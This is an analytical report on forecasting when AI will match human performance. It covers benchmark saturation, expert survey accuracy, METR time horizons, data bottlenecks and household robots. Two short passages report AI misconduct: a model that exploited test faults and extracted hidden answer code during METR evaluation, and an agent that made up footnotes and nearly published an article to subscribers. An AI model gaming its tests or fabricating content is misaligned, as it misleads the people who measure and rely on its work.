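Progress looks less regular across a broader collection of benchmarks. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) gives examples of three patterns. Scores on ImageNet kept rising, while scores on UCF101, a test of recognising actions in videos, levelled off. Scores on PROTEINS, a test that uses protein data, stayed flat for a time and then jumped. A score can level off because it is already close to the maximum, so a flat line doesn't always mean that machines fell short of people.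 But a forecaster who looked at PROTEINS during the flat years could not have known when the jump would come.

### Putting the unsolved tasks back

An invented example shows how much leaving out unsolved tasks can matter. Suppose a forecaster follows ten tasks from the start of data feedback. Systems solved four, after 2, 3, 3 and 5 years. Three others are still unsolved after 10 years, and three newer ones after 4 years. The solved tasks took 3.25 years on average and none took more than five, so a list of only those tasks would seem to confirm the two-to-five-year claim.

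Dividing the four solved tasks by all ten gives 40%, which is too low as an estimate of the chance of success within five years, because three of the tasks haven't had five years yet. Leaving those three out gives four in seven, or 57%, but that ignores the four years they went without a solution. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They often use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts each case for as long as anyone has observed it:

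S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × ...

S(t) is the estimated share of tasks still unsolved after t years. The formula has one bracket for each moment, up to t, at which systems solved something. In each bracket, n is the number of tasks still unsolved and under observation just before that moment, and d is the number solved at it. For the ten tasks, the calculation goes as follows:

1. At 2 years, systems solve one of ten tasks. The share still unsolved is 9/10, or 0.9.
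2. At 3 years, they solve two of the remaining nine. Seven ninths of the 0.9 remain, which is 0.7.
3. At 4 years, they solve nothing, so the estimate stays at 0.7. The three newer tasks leave the count here, because nobody has seen their fifth year. Four tasks remain.
4. At 5 years, systems solve one of those four. Three quarters of the 0.7 remain, which is 0.525.

The estimated chance that a task is solved within five years is therefore 47.5%, although every success came within that time. The data also don't show how long AI typically takes to reach human level on a task, because by this estimate more than half the tasks remain unsolved, and none were solved between the fifth year and the tenth.

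Ten tasks is also a very small sample, and the usual formula for the margin of error puts the five-year chance anywhere from about 11% to 84%. The estimate assumes that newer tasks are about as hard as the older ones were at the same age. They could be harder, because people often pick new tasks on which current systems fail, or easier, because methods and hardware keep improving. No formula can account for tasks that nobody put on the list, so it matters a great deal who chose the tasks and when.

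### Thirty-two tasks chosen in 2016

The best protection against counting only the solved tasks is a list fixed before the results were known. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016 and asked when 32 specific tasks would become feasible for AI. The tasks ranged from playing the video game Angry Birds to writing a story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to try.

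In February 2023 a reviewer went through the list and judged that AI had achieved 10 of the tasks and not the other 22. The ten were:

- winning at poker
- sorting unfamiliar objects into classes
- generating a video of a scene from a new angle
- transcribing speech
- sorting very long lists of numbers
- writing simple Python programs
- answering three kinds of factual question
- explaining a program's moves in a game

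The reviewer was 90% confident that the true number lay between 7 and 15.

This makes 31% of the tasks in a little over six and a half years. The period started at the same time for all 32 tasks, so the simple share needs no correction for newer ones. It is a fairer base rate than any list of successes because it includes the failures. The share within five years was much smaller. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 essay on AI forecasting, dates only four of the ten successes to the end of 2021 or earlier, and the other six to 2022. A forecaster using the list would have got a base rate of one in eight at the end of 2021 and nearly one in three fourteen months later.

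The list still doesn't test the strong claim directly, because it counts years from the survey and not from when data feedback began. Researchers had worked on translation and speech for decades before 2016, and some other tasks may still have had no feedback to learn from by 2023. A defender of the claim can reasonably exclude those tasks. The games are a better test, since a program can practise a game as often as its makers' budget allows. Four of the game tasks put no limit on practice: poker, StarCraft, Angry Birds and the full set of Atari games. The reviewer counted only poker as achieved.

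A more generous judge might also have counted Atari, because DeepMind's Agent57, announced in 2020, beat a standard human score on all 57 games in the usual test set. The absence of Angry Birds from the count is odder, because the game has simple controls and a clear score and looks well suited to learning by trial and error. A likely explanation is that no large laboratory tried very hard. If so, the task may have been feasible in the survey's sense although nobody had done it. The reviewer counted only what developers had shown in public, so 10 is probably too low by the survey's own definition.

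The choice of tasks also makes the count misleading. Grace and colleagues wrote the questions after interviewing machine-learning researchers, and several reflect the research problems of the time more than anything an employer would pay for. One task is to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played. Another allows only 20 minutes of practice on Atari games. A company with plenty of data wouldn't face these limits. Other tasks are so alike that they tend to be solved at about the same time. Alexander reports that judges credited ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, with five of the milestones. The 32 tasks therefore provide much less evidence than 32 independent ones would.

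Some of the verdicts are also disputable. The reviewer first counted StarCraft as achieved, then changed his mind because AlphaStar had not shown that it could beat the best players at least half the time. He counted transcription because software did better than a typical person, but the task specified a variety of accents and a noisy room, and one reader who tried a noisy recording found that the software did worse than a person would. For the Python task, the system was supposed to get only a description of the result and some examples, but the models that passed had trained on public code, which contains many copies of the same algorithms.

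### The same list ten years on

The summer of 2026 was ten years after the survey. Nobody has published a scoring of the whole list for that date, so the table gives a rough update. The verdicts marked "informal" are judgements made for this comparison, and nobody has reviewed them.

| Task not counted in February 2023 | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Write a good school history essay | Alexander dates this to 2023 | Achieved (Alexander) |
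| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | By 2025 the main translation contest had moved on to harder texts than ordinary news | Probably achieved (informal) |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, where the best contestant got 90 | Probably achieved (informal) |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Agent57's scores from 2020 | Arguable (informal) |

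Adding the first three to the original ten makes 13 of 32, or about 41%, and counting Atari would make it 14. Seven more tasks are hard to judge without a careful test: reading aloud like a voice actor, recognising an object after seeing it once, staffing a bank's phone line, writing a hit song, imitating a particular singer's songs, choosing and proving publishable theorems, and outrunning the fastest people over five kilometres on two legs. If Atari and all seven counted, the total would be 21, or about 66%. The ten-year figure for this list is therefore between about 41% and 66%, and a strict judge would put it near the bottom of that range.

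### What the experts expected

The 2016 forecasts were fairly good overall. Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' probabilities and found that respondents expected 20 of the 32 tasks to be feasible within ten years. But the forecasts depended heavily on the wording of the question. Some respondents gave the year by which a task had a 50% chance of being feasible, and others gave the chance that it would be feasible within ten years. Grace (2017) reports that the median respondent expected 28 tasks within ten years on one wording and 16 on the other. For a hit song, respondents who gave a date typically said there would be a 50% chance in ten years, while those who gave a probability for ten years typically said 27.5%.

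Alexander compared the median dates with what had happened by mid-2023. By his count, the experts had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. They expected AI to write simple Python programs and transcribe speech accurately in 2026, but he dates these to 2021 and 2022. They also expected AI to win at Angry Birds and StarCraft by 2020 and a robot to fold laundry by 2021, and none of these had happened. They were exactly right about the school essay. Most of the tasks achieved sooner than expected involved language or code, and most of the late ones involved games or robots.

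The February 2023 reviewer also calculated the forecasts' Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)² over all the forecasts, where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21, only slightly better than saying 50% every time. Their score would have been worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to happen 1.5 times as soon (0.29), so at that point, at least, they had no obvious lean towards optimism or pessimism.

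The next set of forecasts did much worse. In the summer of 2022, Grace's team put the same questions to a new group of researchers, only about 6% of whom had answered the first time. Alexander found nine milestones that came earlier than this group expected and none that came later. The group predicted that AI would win at poker in 2027, although the program Pluribus had beaten leading professionals in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended, and the group had expected the five milestones it met to take between four and ten years.

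The count of nine early and none late is less lopsided than it looks, because it has a selection problem of its own. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey for a task still unsolved was 2024, so in mid-2023 no unsolved task could yet have counted as late. Even so, Alexander found that eight milestones came before the date by which the experts gave them a 10% chance of happening. If the experts had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 ever would have. This is good evidence that they underestimated progress, although some of the eight had already happened when they answered.

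Alexander's explanation is that many respondents didn't have a date in mind. They may have said "about six years" to mean that a problem was hard but not hopeless, and would have said the same in any year. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median milestone date moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if respondents had kept giving the same number of years. If Alexander is right, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because many of the tasks it placed at a middling distance happened to be solved around then. The same doubt applies to any forecast of "within five years", including those that support the claim this report examines, because a forecaster who gives that answer every year will eventually be right if the task is ever solved.

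### Later surveys

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed 296 researchers, mostly in late 2019. They asked when AI would have publicly achieved a task, which is a stricter standard than the feasibility standard used in a 2016 survey and should lead to later dates. Several dates were earlier instead. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey.

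Grace and colleagues gave 2049 rather than 2059 for the same 2016 question, and Alexander gives 2046. Part of this thirteen-year spread comes from different ways of combining the answers, so small movements between surveys may mean little. Zhang and colleagues also surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again and matched 49 of them with their earlier answers. This group's date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change was not statistically significant.

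After ChatGPT's release, forecasts for the 32 tasks moved one year earlier on average. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, found that 21 of the dates had moved earlier since the previous year and 11 had moved later.

AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, but collected the answers in December 2024. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers surveyed gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. For the automation of every occupation, the researchers gave a 50% chance by 2098. AI Impacts says it doesn't know why the gap is so large, though the definitions and wording may explain part of it.

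About 10% of the people invited to take the survey replied, and the analysis used 1,580 responses. The organizers think the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences and in the journal where the organizers found people to invite. Those researchers see new systems before anyone else, but they also have more reason to be enthusiastic about them.

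None of these distant dates can be checked yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record at predicting general human-level AI, so nobody can check how well calibrated they are. Their forecasts can be checked only on narrow tasks, where they were roughly right once and once predicted far slower progress than occurred.

More recent evidence suggests that expert forecasts are too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a standing panel of AI experts, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a separate public survey, in which forecasters greatly underestimated 2025 scores on Cybench, a test of computer-hacking skills. These findings are good reason to expect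 benchmark scores to rise faster than experts say, but they don't show that experts also underestimate how soon AI systems will do the work the benchmarks are meant to represent.

Some of the panel's other numbers are easy to misread. One example, discussed under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, is a figure of 23% for a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. The institute presented this as the probability that the scenario would come true, but it had asked the experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the scenario was the closest match to reality. An expert could expect 23% of the panel to say so and still think the scenario very unlikely. The institute corrected the report after a critic pointed out the error.

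In April 2016 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told investors that computers could be better than people at "seeing, hearing, language" within five to ten years. BigDataWire's *AI to Surpass Human Perception in 5 to 10 Years, Zuckerberg Says* put the window at 2021 to 2026, which has now passed. He was partly right about hearing: some software now beats ordinary listeners in heavy noise but still makes many more errors with some accents than with others.

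### Forecasts about one person's job

The Epoch AI staff member who tried to automate their own work took the tasks from the job rather than from a test that a computer can mark, so their forecasts avoid one weakness of benchmarks. Besides the article described earlier, the staff member judged two other tasks by the same standard.

One task was to rebuild the interactive website for an economic model with more than forty adjustable settings. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, produced a working site, but many of its predictions differed from the real model's and some features were missing. The staff member put the chance of success at 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by late 2027.

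The other task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter, which takes a person about two hours. One AI agent struggled even to copy the text. Another copied it but made up the footnotes, and its cursor hovered over the button that would have published the post to more than ten thousand subscribers. The forecast was again a 10% chance that AI could do the task by the end of 2026, with a 50% chance by mid-2028.

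None of these forecasts had come due by early October 2026. The first date is the end of 2026, and the results then will provide little evidence either way. The forecaster gives the three tasks chances of 10%, 5% and 10% of being solved by that date. If success at one task doesn't affect the others, the probability that all three will still be unsolved is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 77%. The forecaster therefore expects three failures, and a single success would be only mildly surprising. The dates with 50% chances will be more informative, but they run from late 2027 to early 2029.

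Three tasks can't supply a base rate for office work, especially when the same person chose them because they looked difficult for AI, made the forecasts, and will judge the results. But Epoch published the tasks while AI systems were still failing at them. If all three are unsolved in 2030, they will still be on the record, whereas a chart of benchmarks that AI has passed would omit them.

Even a list like this can leave out the slowest parts of a job, because people often notice those only after machines have taken over the rest. Epoch's staff prepare for podcast interviews mainly by writing questions in advance. One staff member expects that once an AI writes better questions than they do, the hard part will become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Someone listing the job's tasks today might well write "prepare the interview" and leave out the follow-up questions.

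## General-purpose models that pass human scores within months

Go programs, mammogram readers and driverless cars are narrow systems, each built for one task. Large language models are general-purpose. Developers train them on broad data, and people apply them to many tasks. Since late 2023 these models have gone from far below the human score to well above it on several hard tests, often in about a year, while narrow systems took two or three years even in the fast cases.

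| Test | Human score | Early machine score | Later machine score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 65%, experts in the field | 39%, late 2023 | 87.7%, December 2024 | About a year |
| ARC-AGI-2, visual puzzles | About 60%, average test-taker | 3.0%, May 2025 | 84.6%, February 2026 | 9 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar games | 100% | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | 6 months, still short of the human score |
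| FrontierMath Tier 4, research mathematics | No standard score | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |

According to Margondai and colleagues, people with PhD-level knowledge of the relevant field got 65% of GPQA questions right, or 74% if mistakes they later recognised as their own are excluded. OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than both. An independent audit found that the large majority of questions in one widely used part of the test were sound.

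In ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few coloured grids before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The human score to beat is much lower here because the test-takers were not specialists. They succeeded in 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts, with a median time of 2.2 minutes. An AI system passed the average test-taker in February 2026. In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues still listed these puzzles among the more durable human advantages, based on results from 2025.

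ARC-AGI-3 puts the player into a simple game without instructions. People can solve all the games, so OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was still below the human bar when it scored 62.7%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, got that score with its standard harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. On the same day, the foundation tested Astra with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory, and Astra scored 99.9%. The lower score is the fair one for comparing models, but someone who only wants the task done may not care whether the skill is in the model or in the software around it.

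The two FrontierMath scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI, which runs the test, replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Correcting errors can raise a score, but even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been faulty, the corrections would explain less than half of the rise of more than 90 points.

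Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad are easier to trust because the problems were new and outside judges marked the answers. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems reached silver-medal standard with 28 points out of 42, but experts had to translate the problems into a formal language and the systems needed days of computing. A year later Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35, enough for a gold medal, working in ordinary language and within the human time limit.

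Other cases of AI passing human scores depend on a weak human baseline. A system from Microsoft researchers diagnosed up to 85.5% of 304 difficult cases from a medical journal, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists, and the researchers didn't let them look anything up or ask a colleague. Even after discounting results like this, Margondai and colleagues conclude that models that pass an expert baseline typically take one to two years to do so.

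These times start from an early score on a new test, and test designers tend to choose problems that current models fail but might soon solve. Counting from GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI released in 2019, models took nearly six years to pass the human score on GPQA and seven on ARC-AGI-2, slightly longer than the claimed two to five years. But the same family of methods passed human scores on all of these tests, whereas AlphaGo's success at Go did not help AI read mammograms.

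### What drove the gains

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and code. This stage, called pretraining, teaches the model a good deal about subjects such as chemistry and programming without anyone collecting feedback on them. More computing power lets developers train larger models for longer, and lets a finished model work through a problem at length before it answers.

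Developers then use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check:

1. They collect problems with a checkable result, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that must pass certain tests.
2. The model makes several attempts at each problem.
3. A program marks every attempt right or wrong.
4. Training makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and the steps in the wrong ones less likely.

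Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. In a common version of the method, the size of each adjustment depends on how far an attempt's reward is from that average, so each right attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works best on problems the model can already solve occasionally, and good pretraining makes those first successes possible.

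Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how an AI can write many mathematics problems, keep those whose answers are verified, and use them to train later models. This approach is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, gives the example of choosing a new research direction.

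### How much came from users

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks provides data feedback but not data from use, because no user takes part. The leading laboratories don't publish how much of a model's improvement came from its users, but users probably contributed little to the scores in the table. Few customers ask an assistant to solve coloured-grid puzzles or research-level mathematics problems, and those who do rarely know whether the answer is right. Coding is the most likely exception, because programmers' responses already help train Cursor's models.

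Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they found Anthropic's models improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considered this estimate very uncertain too.

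A model that helps write its successor's code is in use, but the successor doesn't necessarily learn from how well that help worked. So this doesn't count as data from use either, unless Anthropic trains on the records. Outsiders can't check the estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors speed up their own research.

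The recent results therefore support forecasts that AI will quickly reach human level on tasks a computer can check, but not the idea that a product reaches human level by learning from its customers. A forecaster who expects AI to reach human level in nursing or management in two years needs some other reason to think that feedback will be as easy to get in those fields.

### Measuring progress in hours of human work

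In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to do it, because percentage scores on different tests can't be compared. They used 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, ranging from a few seconds (picking out a file by its name) to eight hours or more. They timed people on most of them and ran AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it is expected to complete half the time.

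The calculation fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person takes, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The average β for METR's tasks is about 0.6.

From this we can calculate how much shorter a task must be for a model to succeed more often. At 80% success the odds are four to one, so the task must be ln 4 / 0.6, or about 2.3, doublings shorter than the model's 50% horizon, which is about a fifth of the length. This agrees with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons are 4 to 6 times shorter. For 99% success the task must be about 200 times shorter, so a model with a 16-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about five minutes. METR has too few tasks to confirm the curve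 at such high success rates, so the five-minute figure is only a rough guide to the gap between succeeding half the time and succeeding reliably.

GPT-2's horizon was 2 seconds, and o3's was 110 minutes in 2025. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time over the whole period at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. METR (2026) repeated the measurement with more long tasks and got 196 days for the full series, but 89 days for models released since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year (doubling every 110 days), up from threefold a year before 2024.

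According to that analysis, growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing power. A developer that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can easily increase that amount tenfold. If reinforcement learning already uses half, it can't grow much faster than the developer's total computing power.

METR has had trouble telling whether the slowdown has begun, because the best models can now complete nearly all of its test tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, recounts predicting in January 2026 that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than double the roughly five hours of a model released two and a half months earlier, and she decided that her forecast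 had been much too cautious. But the confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Cheating also makes the measurements less reliable. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

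In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin also objects to the human times. He argues that METR took them from a very small and biased sample of its researchers' peers, and that the tasks are unrealistic. Human times that are too long wouldn't necessarily affect the trend, though. If every time were twice what it should be, correcting them would halve each horizon but leave the doubling time the same. The trend would be wrong only if the percentage error grew or shrank with the length of the task, which is possible, because METR relies more on guesses for the longest tasks.

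### The same measure outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and, with a different calculation, to Tesla's self-driving software. For science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the horizons were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. On tests of using a computer by looking at web pages or the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter and about two years behind, but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's software doubled only about every 20 months.

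If a system starts with a one-minute horizon that doubles every four months, as the software models' did, its horizon reaches about 550 hours after five years, or more than three months of full-time work. If the horizon doubles every 20 months, it reaches eight minutes. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential, which supports fast progress, but exponential growth doesn't guarantee human level within five years.

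METR also expects benchmarks to be easier than real tasks in the same field. Benchmarks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so developers can readily use reinforcement learning to improve their models' results. Driving was the only entry that didn't come from a benchmark, and it was by far the slowest, but one case can't show that real-world feedback was the reason. The comparison also left out most of what nurses and managers do, although these are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

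Megan Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). According to Newsroom America, they added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. They asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But horizons on the checkable tasks kept growing exponentially.

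### High scores and finished work

A benchmark can overstate or understate a model's ability. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real bugs in open-source software, and tests check each fix. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of those 138, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that fixed every bug correctly might therefore score only 84%.

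OpenAI, which later audited the harder SWE-bench Pro as well, also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and this raises their scores. Margondai and colleagues cite a check in which models, given only the description of a fault, could name the file containing it far more often for projects in the benchmark than for other projects. An employer can't tell from either kind of error how many faults a model would fix in the company's own code.

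A harder version of a computer-use test can quickly reopen the gap between AI and human scores. On the original OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, Epoch AI put the human score at about 73% and the typical time at under two minutes. The best systems then scored a little over 40% and have since improved considerably. When OSWorld 2.0 came out in June 2026, the full-completion score was 20.6%. That figure may already understate what the best current models can do, given how fast scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose. But it shows that a system that scores well on short tasks can't necessarily finish longer ones.

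OpenAI's GDPval test is closer to a job, because its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations. Professionals judged the results without knowing who produced them, and rated the best model of 2025 as good as or better than the human expert in just under half of the comparisons. Performance had roughly tripled in a single generation of models, so the trend is more useful for forecasting than the 2025 level.

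In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published a direct test of research ability, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better when the researchers tried it on one of the questions. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and authors may be especially strict about work on their own subject. Still, an employer who wanted to replace a researcher would need similar experts to accept the work.

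OpenAI has more data, from its own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents completed research tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates in one breakdown ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI also warns that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved.

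For a rough comparison with METR's figures, a rise from 23% to 46% on METR's curve, with β at 0.6, means the horizon grew by about 1.7 doublings. That took seven months, so the horizon doubled about every four months, much as it did on METR's benchmark. But OpenAI's October results put the 50% horizon for real research tasks at only around two hours, while METR had estimated at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring.

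Much of that difference may arise because METR timed contractors who were new to each project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own software problems, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that takes a newcomer 16 hours could therefore take someone who knew the project about one to three hours. The newcomer's disadvantage is probably smaller on projects lasting months, because even an expert would have to learn a lot along the way.

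In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap is larger than that and growing. He estimates that the horizon for real tasks at 80% success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives horizons 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. His OpenAI figure already allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. This is compatible with a four-month doubling time at 50% success if agents got better at tasks they used to fail without becoming dependable at the ones they could already do.

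### Will scarce data slow progress?

If reinforcement learning works best when results are easy to check, progress could slow when developers turn to work whose results aren't. In July 2026 Transformer reported the views of several people who expect such a slowdown. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. People who run chip factories or plan long research programmes know a great deal that they have never written down, and some of the relevant experiments haven't been done.

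Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. Developers would need months of recordings to begin. They would then have to learn how to train on this new kind of data, and he expects the first attempt to fail. Such delays could add years to a process that others expect to take months.

Peter McIntyre also sees a shortage of people. He runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for AI companies. Building an environment that teaches a model to resist malicious instructions requires experts in attacking AI systems, and few are available to hire. He warns that developers who rush will "just produce slop". AI can't yet take over much of this work, at least at OpenAI, where agents succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models.

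Artificial data may not be able to replace real examples. A model must already understand a messy workplace to generate realistic examples of it, and sceptics say it can gain that understanding only from real ones. Patel suspects that models will need huge numbers of recordings of human experts in every field.

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, replies that better learning algorithms will need far less data. People show that this is possible, since a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, a tiny fraction of what Waymo's cars needed. Davidson expects AI systems to take over AI research first, because code is easy to check and the experts are close at hand, and then to discover a more efficient way to learn. If the resulting system could quickly learn law, games and drug discovery, it would probably have a general ability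 to learn, and a small amount of real-world data might be enough to confirm that this ability extended to other fields.

The teenager example is weaker evidence than it looks, because people have had 16 or more years of practice at seeing, moving and predicting what others will do by the time they start driving lessons. Teenagers are still far more efficient than current models, but 20 hours is a misleading target. Reed also doubts that automated researchers would be good at inventing new kinds of learning, a step Davidson's argument depends on.

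METR's findings from its visit to Anthropic give Davidson some support. According to Infobae, METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress over the following 12 months. But METR wasn't confident in that conclusion, and the progress it measured was on tasks that are easy to check. Reed and McIntyre are mainly worried about tasks that are harder to check, and the poor results on METR's judgement tasks give some support to their concern.

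A better test would be to give a new model a few weeks of records from a trade it had not been trained on, then have experienced workers judge its output. Reed's objection would be much weaker if small amounts of data were enough in several unrelated trades. If each trade needed its own large dataset, the time taken to reach human level would depend on how fast someone could collect it.

Transformer reports that both sides broadly agree that building AI systems able to do everything people can will require new discoveries. They disagree about whether the discoveries will come within months of automating AI research or take five years, twenty or longer. Davidson's reply therefore doesn't support the strong form of the two-to-five-year claim, which assumes that existing methods will be enough once the data is available.

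## A task still unsolved: household chores by robots

Robots still fail at most household chores, and data from robots in use has only begun to arrive. Nobody knows how long they will take to match people at chores, so a forecaster can try out the argument on this case without hindsight.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI, reports that robots succeed in only 12% of "real household tasks". Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a summary of the survey, gives folding clothes and washing dishes as examples, and Margondai and colleagues repeat the figure. But the figure comes from a simulated contest, the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, where the top team's software fully completed 12.4% of its attempts at 50 chores in three virtual houses. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), which introduced the benchmark the contest is based on, includes only an initial study of whether skills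 learned in a simulated apartment carry over to the real one.

### From 12% to 41% in a year

The figure was also out of date by November 2026. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* that their software came second in that year's contest and fully completed 41.2% of its attempts on the organisers' private test. The organisers had doubled the number of chores to 100 and cut the time limit from twice the average human time to one and a half times. But the 50 new chores may have been easier, since people took about 306 seconds on average to demonstrate them, compared with 397 for the original 50.

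*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) gives a closer comparison, from a team that won in 2025 and came ninth in 2026. On the original 50 chores, the share of goals their trained model met rose from 26.0% to 37.1%, despite the tighter time limit. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reports 57.6% on 50 of the 2026 chores, using models specialised for different chores. Both teams measured their own results.

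None of this progress came from user data. The organisers supplied 200 human demonstrations of each chore in both years, and kept the same ones for the original 50 chores. Better training and stronger underlying models probably produced most of the gain, although demonstrations of the new chores may have helped with the old ones. Robots could therefore reach human level at chores within five years mainly for reasons other than user data.

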